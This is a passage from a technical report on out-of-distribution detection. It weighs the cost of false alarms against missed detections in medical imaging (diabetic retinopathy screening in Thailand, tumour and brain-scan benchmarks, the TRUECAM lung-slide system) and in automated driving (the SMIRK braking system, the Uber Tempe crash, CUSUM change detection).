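General-purpose detectors, which get no such examples, also tend to detect irrelevant images more easily than unknown diseases. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to tell one new image apart from the training images, and treats the image as unfamiliar if the network learns this quickly. On microscope images of tumour cells, its AUROC was 98.3% against images from unrelated medical uses but 69.0% against other tumour types. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gap for its own detector,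 whose AUROC averaged 93.7% against other types of image and 83.3% against classes missing from the training data.

There are exceptions. On a COVID-19 collection, the detector from Abdi's group did worse against other types of image (70.7%) than against the missing class (89.3%). In OpenMIBOOD, a classifier of surgical instruments labelled many pictures of bowel polyps "no instrument", with higher confidence scores than it gave to familiar pictures. That label may be right, but a detector based on the classifier's confidence would fail to flag these pictures.

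### When a quality check turns patients away

Repeating a photograph is a minor inconvenience only if the clinic can take a better one. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when clinics could not. They observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy. The system is several years old, so the figures describe its early use, not what such systems can do today.

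Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Answers usually came back one to two weeks later. The new system could give a result while the patient waited. However, it was trained on high-quality images, and its designers made it reject any photograph below a certain quality.

Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the study (April 2020), the system refused more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing refused images and were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in them. The system also had to upload each image, and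 one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to 10 patients in the first two hours.

A quality check of this kind resembles an OOD detector, because both withhold the model's answer when the input differs from its training data. The check looks for known faults such as blur or darkness, whereas an OOD detector should also respond to differences that nobody listed in advance. A refusal affects the patient in the same way whichever of the two caused it.

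The share of patients affected by refusals can be larger than the share of images refused. Suppose a clinic photographs both eyes, the system refuses 20% of images, and the clinic refers any patient with at least one refused image. If refusals in the two eyes are independent, 36% of patients are referred. If both images are always refused together, for example because the room is dark, 20% are referred.

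A refusal can also leave disease undetected, which the usual counts of false alarms overlook. Suppose that the system refuses 200 of 1,000 patients, that 20 of those 200 have disease that needs treatment, and that a share $n$ of the refused patients never make the second visit. The refusals then leave $20n$ sick patients undiagnosed. If the system had answered instead, with a sensitivity $s$ on these poor images, it would have missed $20(1-s)$ of them. Refusing finds more of the disease only if

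$$n < 1 - s.$$

If 30% of patients don't make the trip to the specialist and the model would have detected 80% of disease in the poor images, refusing those images leaves six sick patients undiagnosed, compared with four if the model had answered. This comparison leaves out healthy patients whom the model would have wrongly referred, and assumes that the specialist finds all the disease in those who attend. Even so, a clinic that cannot offer a prompt second examination should accept some images that a large hospital would refuse.

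A later prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatens sight. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and photographs the system could not grade, so it does not show how often the system refused to grade. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*, reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were refused on quality grounds. A system can therefore be highly accurate on the images it grades and still leave many patients without an answer.

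### A changed scanner or stain

A new scanner changes every image that follows, so its effects build up. Suppose a clinic processes 500 scans a day, and a new scanner lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%. If nobody notices, the model makes 25 extra errors a day, or 1,500 in 60 working days. If a detector raises the alarm on the first day and the clinic stops using the model for ten working days to check it, doctors read 5,000 scans without its help. Stopping does less harm than carrying on if an extra wrong diagnosis is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a scan read without the model. If the check finds that accuracy has not changed, doctors have read those 5,000 scans without the model's help and prevented no extra errors by doing so.

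Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks should not count such images as familiar, as OpenOOD does. Hospitals often have too little training data, partly because of privacy rules, to build a model that works on images from every scanner, so warning about the change can be more useful than trying to make the model robust to it.

Their benchmark covers recognising dividing cells in microscope images of tumours, naming the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in brain MRI. For each task, it includes images taken under changed conditions: new slide scanners, surgical smoke, and a different MRI scanner or type of MRI image. It also includes near-OOD images, which have different content: other tumours, other operations and instruments, brains with strokes or tumours, and CT scans of the brain. The table gives the AUROC (%)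 of four of the 24 methods. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features with logits, and the multi-layer Mahalanobis score adds up distances measured at several stages of the network.

| Method | Cells: new scanners | Cells: other tumours | Surgery: smoke | Surgery: other operations | Brain: changed MRI | Brain: other disease or CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 99.2 | 91.8 | 65.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
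| ViM | 59.7 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 81.1 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.0 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 55.4 | 98.8 | 97.7 |
| Softmax confidence | 53.4 | 55.9 | 32.0 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 53.5 |

On the microscope images, three of the four methods could barely detect that the slide scanner had changed. The multi-layer score detected the change almost every time, because it uses the early stages of the network, which respond to the colours and edges that a new scanner alters. The other methods use the last stage, where much of that information has been lost.

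The smoke results are stranger, since two of the methods scored smoky pictures as more familiar than clear ones. Gutbrod's group point out that the smoke is often subtle and away from the instrument, and the network has been trained to focus on instruments. Missing the smoke does no harm if the network still identifies the instrument correctly. The same smoke could hide the features that a different model needs to recognise organs.

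A change of equipment can be as serious as a new disease. The CT scans in the benchmark come from the same people as the MRI scans, so the correct diagnoses are the same, and under a strict definition this is a covariate shift. But the brain shrinkage that helps to identify Alzheimer's disease is harder to see on CT, so Gutbrod and colleagues expect the model to be unreliable on these scans and class them as near-OOD.

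### A disease without a label

Gutbrod and colleagues rank the methods by performance on near-OOD images, because a miss there can lead to a misdiagnosis. The average near-OOD FPR95 was 48.8% for ViM and 91.7% for softmax confidence, compared with the 95% expected from random guessing.

The paper's definition of FPR95 mixes the two conventions, so these figures could be missed-detection rates or false-alarm rates. Either would be bad for a clinic with 10,000 scans, 100 of which show an unknown disease.

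| Method | Threshold gives 5% false alarms | Threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar scans |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 49 missed, 495 false alarms | 5 missed, about 4,830 false alarms |
| Softmax confidence | 92 missed, 495 false alarms | 5 missed, about 9,080 false alarms |

Under the first reading, the model misdiagnoses about half of the patients with an unknown disease, even with ViM. Under the second, nearly half of patients with familiar conditions face an unnecessary review, and staff who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss them.

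Gutbrod and colleagues call the multi-layer Mahalanobis score's results potentially misleading, despite its low FPR95 of 12.0%. The score's performance dropped sharply on a set of microscope images in which the tumour type differed from the training data but the scanner, laboratory and species were the same. It separated another set almost perfectly, but in that set the tumour, species, scanner and laboratory all differed. Much of its high rank comes from recognising equipment, so it would give little protection to a patient with a rare tumour whose slide goes through the usual scanner.

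The researchers also tuned the methods on examples from the same near-OOD collections they used for testing. A hospital would rarely have examples of a disease it has not yet encountered, so its results could be worse.

Softmax confidence did badly partly because the classifier was often more confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. When the surgical model labelled an instrument from its own kind of operation "Grasper", its average confidence was 79%. When it gave the same label to robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, its average confidence was 94%. The robotic instruments lay close to the graspers in the network's features, and Gutbrod's group suggest that the classifier uses this label for tools that don't clearly fit another class. A threshold on confidence would therefore tend to flag real graspers before robotic tools.

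The brain-scan model's outputs for "cognitively normal" were nearly the same on scans from stroke patients as on familiar scans. The model had only learned to look for Alzheimer's disease, so it could label a stroke patient as normal with no sign of doubt. A doctor who saw the scan would probably notice the stroke, but a system that sends only doubtful scans to a doctor would not pass this one on.

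Outside imaging, laboratories can classify a tumour by its DNA methylation, the pattern of chemical marks on its DNA. For *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) collected 33 samples that a classifier in clinical use had labelled wrongly, all from tumour types outside the training data. A neural-network classifier gave 14 of the 33 a confidence above 0.9, the threshold for clinical use. Such errors can therefore still pass a high clinical threshold, but 14 in 33 is not an estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers chose samples that had already been misclassified.

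Alom's group describe how both errors affect the patient. Misidentifying the tumour type can lead to the wrong therapy or the wrong schedule of follow-up examinations. An alarm can lead to a review by a specialist pathologist, another molecular test or a discussion by a tumour board. These steps can be the right response to a rare tumour, but they delay treatment for a patient whose tumour the classifier had identified correctly.

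Their detector compares a sample's features with the main direction of each known class. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar clinical samples, it wrongly flagged only about 6.5% of the familiar ones, which is far better than the results in OpenMIBOOD. The unfamiliar samples it missed were closely related to tumours in its training data, so the subtle cases were the hardest to detect, as with the microscope images.

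### Lung slides with no cancer in them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, describe TRUECAM, a system they built around models that classify lung cancer on microscope slides as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. TRUECAM shows what a developer can achieve against one foreseeable kind of unfamiliar input, a slide of normal lung tissue submitted by mistake. Both labels are wrong for such a slide, and the patient may appear to have cancer in tissue that has none.

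TRUECAM starts with a modified network designed to keep images that look different far apart in its features, so that unfamiliar slides stand out. A filter then discards the regions of each slide that don't help distinguish the two cancers. Finally, a conformal method returns the set of cancer types that remain plausible. If the set contains both types, the system in effect abstains, and the case goes to a pathologist.

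TRUECAM made fewer errors than an ordinary model on familiar slides, partly because it could abstain and partly because it was better trained. In test groups of 89 patients, the ordinary model misdiagnosed about 14. TRUECAM, set to include the correct type in its answer for 95% of patients, misdiagnosed fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15, so roughly one patient in six had to wait for a pathologist's decision.

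The researchers tested the OOD detector with 218 slides of normal tissue taken from near lung tumours. The detector had an AUROC of 96.0% with a conventional network, and 98.3% and 99.3% with two larger models pretrained on many kinds of pathology slide. When set to catch 98.0% of the normal slides, the detector with the conventional network also flagged 13.1% of the cancer slides. If 1% of 10,000 slides were normal tissue, it would catch 98 of the 100 normal slides and raise about 1,297 false alarms. It would still be better than no detector if missing a normal slide were more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming that correct alarms do no harm.

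The researchers also report that without the OOD detector, the conformal sets contained the right answer only 47.7% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The figure is this low largely because half of the test slides were normal. A normal slide has no correct cancer type, so sets that were right for 95% of the cancer slides would be right for about 47.5% of all the slides. If 1% of slides were normal, the same calculation would give about 94%. A typical laboratory would therefore not see a fall from 95% to 47.7%, though the detector would still matter to the patients in that 1%.

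A false alarm also does less harm here than in the Thai clinics. A hospital with a pathologist on site can have the slide read by the method it used before it had the model, and the patient loses only the benefit of a faster or more accurate answer. In Thailand, the specialist was available only at another clinic on another day. Two systems with identical error rates could therefore need very different thresholds, depending on how easily a specialist can review the case.

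Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test TRUECAM with pathologists in routine work, and they call for prospective studies of how pathologists would use or override it and how patients would fare. Alom and colleagues also leave fuller prospective validation and clinical integration to future work. The prospective Thai study took place in real clinics, but it assessed a disease-screening system with a quality check, not an OOD detector. Retina specialists also reviewed every image as a safety measure, so the results don't show how safe the system would have been on its own.

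### Who gets flagged?

False-alarm rates can differ greatly between groups of patients, and an average does not show this. Abdi and colleagues list rare diseases, new equipment and patient groups missing from the training data among the sources of unfamiliar inputs. If patients from such a group look different on a scan, a detector that works as intended may reject their scans more often, even when the model would have diagnosed the patients correctly.

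This can happen with the nearest-neighbour score, which for $k = 50$ is the distance to the fiftieth-closest training image. If a group has only 30 training images, at least 20 of the 50 closest images to a new patient from that group must come from outside it. When the network represents the groups differently, the fiftieth-closest image will be farther away than it is for a patient with hundreds of similar training images, so the new patient is more likely to trigger an alarm.

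In one test by Wagner and colleagues, a model looks for an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The training scans show no pacemakers or other support devices, and the test counts scans with a pacemaker as unfamiliar. A perfect detector would therefore reject the scan of every patient with a pacemaker, although these patients have heart problems and may particularly need the examination. Whether the rejections protect them depends on how well the model reads their scans. In another test, the unfamiliar images are photographs of skin with a ruler in the picture. Those rejections are easier to resolve, because staff can remove the ruler and take another photograph.

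The actual detectors were far from perfect. The paper's FPR95 values must be false-alarm rates at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images, because they correspond to whole numbers of familiar images. At that threshold, the best method flagged 60.5% of the patients without a pacemaker, and softmax confidence flagged all of them. The best method also took 40 seconds to 4 minutes per image, depending on the collection, which would delay every patient.

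The TRUECAM study provides some evidence that refusals can differ by race and sex, and that developers can reduce the difference. The researchers compared the average size of the conformal sets across groups. A set with both cancer types counts as an abstention, so a group with larger sets gets fewer definite answers. With a conventional network and a 90% target, TRUECAM reduced the racial gap in set size by 42% on one collection and 27% on another, compared with an ordinary model that used the same conformal method. The gap between the sexes fell by 52% and 73%, and gaps in accuracy between racial groups fell by 38% and 78%.

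These results are evidence against the idea that a more cautious system must treat rare groups worse. But they concern cases where the system declined to choose between two known cancers, not alarms from the OOD detector, which could follow a different pattern. With the larger pretrained models, TRUECAM's classifications were at least as fair as the originals in most comparisons, but not all.

A hospital could also set a separate threshold for each patient group, much as class-wise thresholds are set for each diagnosis. Suppose in the worked example that familiar scans have a mean score of 2 for most patients but 1.5 for a smaller group. Unfamiliar scans have a mean of 0 in both groups, and low scores trigger alarms. The table shows the results for the smaller group.

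| Threshold for the smaller group | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.355, the same as for everyone else | 12.6% | 36% |
| −0.145, chosen to give 5% false alarms | 5% | 56% |

With the common threshold, the smaller group's false alarm rate is two and a half times that of other patients. If the group makes up a tenth of the clinic's familiar scans, the overall rate is only 5.8%, so the clinic could easily overlook the difference. A separate threshold for the group lowers its false alarm rate to 5%, the same as for everyone else, but more than half of its unfamiliar scans then pass. The group either loses the benefit of the model more often or gets less protection from its mistakes. Retraining on more scans from the group could reduce both errors if it made the group's familiar scans look as familiar to the detector as everyone else's.

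## What do the two errors cost in automated driving?

A hospital can put a flagged scan aside until a doctor is free, but a moving car has to act on every camera image within a fraction of a second. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car whose camera takes ten images a second travels 3 metres between images. Every response to an alarm carries some risk, whether the car drives on, slows down or stops in its lane. A false alarm in a clinic usually delays the patient's care, whereas one that makes a car brake hard can cause a crash.

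### What the alarm is connected to

The harm from each error depends on what the car does when the detector raises an alarm. Designers can choose among several responses, and an error that is harmless with one response can be fatal with another.

| Effect of an alarm | What a false alarm can lead to | What a missed detection can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows down or stops | Braking for nothing, and a car behind that can't stop in time | The car drives on with a wrong picture of the road |
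| The car cancels an emergency stop | No automatic braking for a real pedestrian | Hard braking for a traffic cone |
| The car deletes an object it thought it saw | A real pedestrian disappears from its list of objects | A phantom object stays on the list |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. A neural network detects pedestrians in the camera image, and an OOD detector then checks whether each detection resembles the pedestrians in the training data. If it doesn't, the car does not brake.

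SMIRK's developers compared two hazards before writing its requirements. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the risk of death is very high, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes when there is no need, which they call ghost braking, this can also be fatal, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. An earlier paper on the system, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), therefore concludes that ghost braking is the main hazard.

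In line with that judgement, their requirements allow the pedestrian-recognition component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but to make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The ranking depends on an attentive driver. Without one, nobody would brake for a pedestrian the system missed, and the developers might well have to reverse the ranking.

### Thirty-six alarms an hour

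A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that checked every image could raise 36 false alarms an hour and still meet a limit of one false detection per 1,000 images. SMIRK should raise far fewer, because it analyses the camera image only when its radar has found an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A detector without such a filter, set to the usual threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs, would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

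To have one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, the detector could flag only one familiar image in 36 million, a rate of about $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$. This is nearly two million times lower than 5%. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a stricter target for road vehicles of at most $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour. If every false alarm counted as a failure, the permitted false-alarm rate would be about $2.8 \times 10^{-13}$ per image.

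Most false alarms would not be failures in that sense. Some would make the car slow slightly, and other systems in the car could override some of the rest. Goldman and Tsotsos make the same allowance for wrong classifications. Still, a detector that can trigger hard braking needs a false-alarm rate far below what benchmarks normally report.

### Waiting for more images

The car could reduce unnecessary braking by acting only when several images in a row trigger an alarm. If false alarms were independent and each had a probability of 0.1%, five in a row would have a probability of $10^{-15}$, and the car would brake unnecessarily about once in three million years of continuous driving.

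In fact, successive images show nearly the same scene, so a shadow or wet patch that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. Let $p$ be the share of familiar images that trigger an alarm and $c$ the probability that a false alarm is followed by another in the next image. With $N$ images an hour, the number of separate false alarms that last for at least $k$ images is

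$$N\,p\,(1-c)\,c^{\,k-1}.$$

For $N = 36{,}000$ and $p = 0.1\%$, this gives:

| Chance that the next image repeats a false alarm | Separate false alarms an hour | Those lasting at least five images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent images) | 36 | 0.000000000036 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.4 |

When 90% of false alarms repeat in the next image, waiting for five images removes only about a third of the interruptions. The rest come from things that look strange as long as they are in view, so waiting longer does not help much.

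Waiting also takes about half a second, in which a car at 30 metres a second travels 15 metres. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 56 metres to stop. A car that starts braking 56 metres from an obstacle just avoids it, but one that waits half a second first hits it at about 56 km/h.

Missed detections rise as well, because the detector must also flag a real hazard in every image of the sequence. If a detector had a 90% chance of flagging a hazard in each image, independently of the others, it would flag the hazard in five successive images only 59% of the time. If the rule allows one miss in five, the figure rises to 92%, but more false alarms also satisfy the rule.

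A delay of this kind occurred in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report of November 2019, the car's sensors registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly switched its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time, it discarded the record of her previous movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

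The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second because they were worried about false alarms. The car started to slow down only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. At around 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in one second.

The delay was part of the car's braking logic, not of an OOD detector. Pedestrians were also a known class, although the software's designers had made no provision for people who crossed away from a crosswalk. The case is still relevant because the engineers faced the same choice between false alarms and delay. The Board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Along with the delay, it also criticised Uber's management of safety.

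### Detecting a change in the stream

A rule that counts alarms discards information, since it treats a score just over the threshold like an extreme one. Statisticians have a better method for data that arrive in sequence, called quickest change-point detection. It assumes that the data follow one distribution until some unknown moment $\gamma$ and a different one afterwards, and it tries to raise an alarm soon after the change. If $\tau$ is the time of the alarm, two quantities describe how well a detector does:

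$$\text{mean time to false alarm} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau], \qquad \text{detection delay} = \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[(\tau-\gamma+1)^+\big].$$

The first is the average time until an alarm if no change ever happens. The second is the average number of steps from the change to the alarm, usually calculated for the worst possible timing of the change and the worst possible observations before it. The superscript plus means an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. These measures suit a car better than AUROC or FPR95 because an engineer can convert them into false alarms per hour and metres driven before the alarm.

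The standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. With $f$ as the distribution of the observations before the change and $g$ the distribution after it, the total after observation $\epsilon_t$ is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln \frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right),$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. Familiar observations push the total down on average and unfamiliar ones push it up. Because the total never falls below zero, an hour of ordinary driving does not delay the response to something strange.

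The clinic example shows how much this can help. Familiar scores followed $N(2,1)$ and unfamiliar ones $N(0,1)$, and a threshold with 5% false alarms missed 36% of unfamiliar scans. Suppose a car's detector has the same two distributions, with independent scores and ten images a second. To a first approximation, the mean time to false alarm is at least $e^b$ images and the delay is $b/2$ images, because each unfamiliar image adds 2 to the total on average. For one false alarm in 10 hours, $b$ is about 12.8 and the delay about 0.64 seconds. For one in 1,000 hours, $b$ is about 17.4 and the delay about 0.87 seconds. At 30 metres a second, the car therefore travels about 7 metres further before the alarm in exchange for a hundredfold reduction in false alarms. As with counting alarms, the gain is smaller if successive scores resemble each other.

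Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, apply this approach to the software that predicts where other road users will go. They argue that a car uses these predictions to plan its route, so a check on single camera images can miss a scene where the predictions are badly wrong. Their detector monitors the prediction errors, such as the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of nearby vehicles.

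Guo and Su found that, even in familiar traffic, prediction errors fall into a low-error group and a high-error group, and the car moves between the two as traffic changes. The high-error group made up between 6% and 42% of cases, depending on the prediction model and the set of traffic recordings. A threshold that suits a quiet motorway would therefore raise constant false alarms at a busy junction, while one that suits the junction would react too slowly on the motorway. Their version of CUSUM uses the latest error to estimate which group the car is in, and applies a separate running total and threshold to each group.

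In simulated sequences where the car tended to stay in one group for a while, the average delay was 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for ordinary CUSUM. The mean time to false alarm rose from about 1,200 steps to about 2,200. When the car stayed in a single group throughout, the delay hardly changed (11.8 steps against 12.3).

Whether that is good enough depends on how long a step lasts. At ten steps a second, the improved detector would take 1.1 seconds to react, during which a car travelling at 30 metres a second would cover 34 metres, and it would raise a false alarm about every four minutes. At two steps a second, false alarms would come about every 19 minutes, but the delay would be 5.6 seconds. Both false alarm rates would be far too high if each alarm triggered emergency braking, but they might be acceptable for a milder response, such as leaving a larger gap. The delay may also be longer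 than these figures, because an error in a predicted path can be measured only once the other vehicles have moved.

The detector performs best when its designers know what the errors will look like after the change. In another test, the delay was 8.2 steps with that knowledge and 12.4 steps when the designers assumed only that errors would grow by some minimum amount. The false-alarm rate stayed about the same because it depends on familiar traffic, just as the rate for the clinic's thresholds depended on familiar data.

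Guo and Su made their unfamiliar scenes by altering recorded vehicle paths while keeping the movements physically possible. The alterations began abruptly at a known moment and were designed to increase the prediction model's errors, by about 30% in several tests. Fog that thickens over several minutes, or a strange scene in which the predictions stay accurate for a while, would be harder to detect. In one test, unfamiliar moments were rare, and the share of alarms that were right, averaged over all thresholds, was only about 11% for one prediction model and 20% for the other, even though the AUROC was 93% and 95%.

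### Unknown objects on the road

Most work on unfamiliar inputs in driving looks for strange objects in single images. A detector scores every pixel so that it can mark a lost crate or a deer on an otherwise familiar road. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) surveys the main test collections. Fishyscapes includes Static, which has synthetic objects inserted into street scenes, and Lost & Found, which has real objects on the road. RoadAnomaly21, part of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, uses pictures of scenes where the strange object was really present, and the object must fall outside the 19 Cityscapes classes.

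In automated driving, FPR95 usually means the share of normal pixels that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the strange ones. This is a false-alarm rate, the opposite of what FPR95 means elsewhere in this report. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports some of the lowest rates. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) both use vision-language models. The last column of the table converts each rate into the number of wrongly flagged pixels in an image of two million pixels.

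| Source | Test images | Normal pixels flagged | Pixels per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OoDDINO* | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 0.06% | about 1,200 |
| *OoDDINO* | Fishyscapes Static | 0.27% | about 5,400 |
| *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* | Fishyscapes Static, validation images | 2.3% | about 46,000 |
| *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly images | 2.89% | about 58,000 |

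These are the developers' own results on different images, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that finding strange objects on a road has become much easier than the general results on near-OOD images imply. On Lost & Found, the road-aware method had a false-alarm rate 24.5 percentage points lower than Maskomaly, an earlier method that also needs no additional training. It found objects most accurately when users described possible strange objects, which again requires somebody to think of them beforehand.

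An engineer cannot tell from a low pixel rate how often the car would brake, because that also depends on how the wrongly flagged pixels are grouped. Software can ignore the 1,200 pixels if they are scattered as single dots, but if they form a patch of about 35 by 35 pixels in the car's lane, they look like an obstacle. Ignoring small patches would also hide real objects that are small or far away, which the car needs to notice early at high speed.

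Some benchmarks therefore also score whole objects. If $G$ is the set of pixels that a strange object covers and $F$ is the set of pixels in the flagged patches that touch it, SegmentMeIfYouCan scores the overlap as follows:

$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{|G \cap F|}{|G \cup F| - |O|}.$$

Here $O$ is the part of $F$ that covers other strange objects, so the detector is not penalised when one patch covers two neighbouring objects. A perfect outline scores 100%. The vision-language paper reports a score of 60.4% on RoadAnomaly21 for Mask2Anomaly, the strong existing method on which it builds. A detector that flags few normal pixels can therefore still outline the object rather badly, which matters if the car must decide whether it can pass.

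The test images were also chosen or made to include unfamiliar objects. Most images from an ordinary drive contain none, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct. Unfamiliar objects are also not always dangerous. An empty plastic bag and a concrete block may both be unfamiliar, but braking hard on a motorway makes sense only for the block.

### What SMIRK's detector did

Borg and colleagues tested a detector as part of SMIRK, a complete braking system. They limited the system to rural roads in clear daylight, speeds of up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. They used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as the unfamiliar objects that should not trigger braking.

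For the detector they chose an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small set of numbers, 1,024 in this case, and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It learns to do this for pictures like those in its training data and tends to rebuild other pictures less accurately. The score is the average squared difference between the original pixels $x_i$ and the rebuilt ones $x'_i$:

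$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The developers first gave the detector the whole camera image. It showed promise at recognising large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not reject the shapes, because they were small compared with the background. The detector worked better when the developers cropped the image to the area that the pedestrian network had marked and stretched the crop to the proportions of an average pedestrian. It was still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

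The test used about 158,000 simulated images of objects within 80 metres. The pedestrian figures and most of the shapes had not been used in training. Without the detector, the network made 330 false detections, a rate of 0.21% per image, which was above the limit of 0.1%. With the detector, it made 23, or 0.015%. The detector rejected every shape that the network had mistaken for a person.

The detector also rejected real pedestrians. Missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% to 3.2% of the images in that range. The detector removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection removed. All of the added misses were within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to stop.

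This ratio depends on how common each kind of object was in the test, where only about 4% of the images showed a shape. The network mistook about 5.2% of the shapes for pedestrians, and the detector wrongly rejected about 1.8% of pedestrians. If those rates held elsewhere, the false detections the detector prevented would outnumber the misses it caused only if more than about 26% of the objects in the car's path were not people.

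Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive a general test for filters that discard detections. Such a filter can't find objects the network overlooked, so it can't raise the share of real objects found. To improve the F1 score, it must remove slightly more wrong detections than correct ones. SMIRK's detector falls far short of this condition. But F1 weights the two errors equally, whereas SMIRK's developers had decided that ghost braking was worse because the driver can't correct it.

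Of the misses the detector added, 2,546 (92%) involved a simulated male construction worker, compared with 203 for a child and 13 for a woman in business clothes. The detector probably reacted to the worker's appearance, since the figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes. He did look unlike those figures, but the network had correctly recognised him as a pedestrian. Real road workers spend far more time on the road than most people, so an error that looks small on average could be concentrated among those most exposed to traffic.

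Another design choice makes such an error worse. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object, whatever later images show. This prevents ghost braking for an object that looks human from one angle. But if the detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first image, the next image, a tenth of a second later, cannot restore the emergency braking.

Borg's group conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, since 3.2% is below the permitted 7%, but one of the results is less clear. Under one requirement, the system may miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences. With the detector, this happened in 2.3% of sequences, up from 0.13% without it. Borg's group count this as a pass because they use a limit of 3% in their results, but it would fail the requirement as originally worded.

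In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started within 20 metres of the car. In 13 further scenarios with a shape, SMIRK never braked. It passed again when the researchers varied the speeds and distances by up to 10%. These tests are too few to rule out the kind of error found in the images. If SMIRK ignored 3% of pedestrians at random, it would still get through 50 scenarios without a failure about one time in five.

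The researchers acknowledge that almost nothing changes between the simulator's scenes except the clouds. A pyramid on an empty road is also easier to detect as unfamiliar than a deer or a person in a wheelchair. The trial is most useful for showing that an OOD detector can meet its target for false braking while causing many more missed pedestrians.

### Requirements for a detector in a car

Jens Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's detector, studied how to turn such test results into requirements. In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), he argues that a system that performs worse but has known limits is better than an excellent one that can fail unexpectedly. Like Guérin's group, he judges a detector by the model's errors, and he measures how those errors change when the detector withholds some of the model's answers.

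In one example, a network labels every pixel of a street scene, and its error is one minus the overlap between the predicted and correct areas. The error must be no more than 5%. The network fails this requirement without a detector and passes if a detector rejects the most unfamiliar pixels, but then it labels only 62% of the image. If the limit were 2%, no rejection threshold would be strict enough, and the developers would have to improve the network, relax the requirement or restrict the conditions in which the car may drive.

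The example used images from the network's own training data, so results on new roads would probably be worse. It also doesn't show where in the image the rejected 38% of pixels are. Losing the labels of distant buildings may not matter, but the car needs to detect whether the area in front of it is road. An average over all pixels can therefore meet a written requirement even if the labels in the car's own lane are lost.

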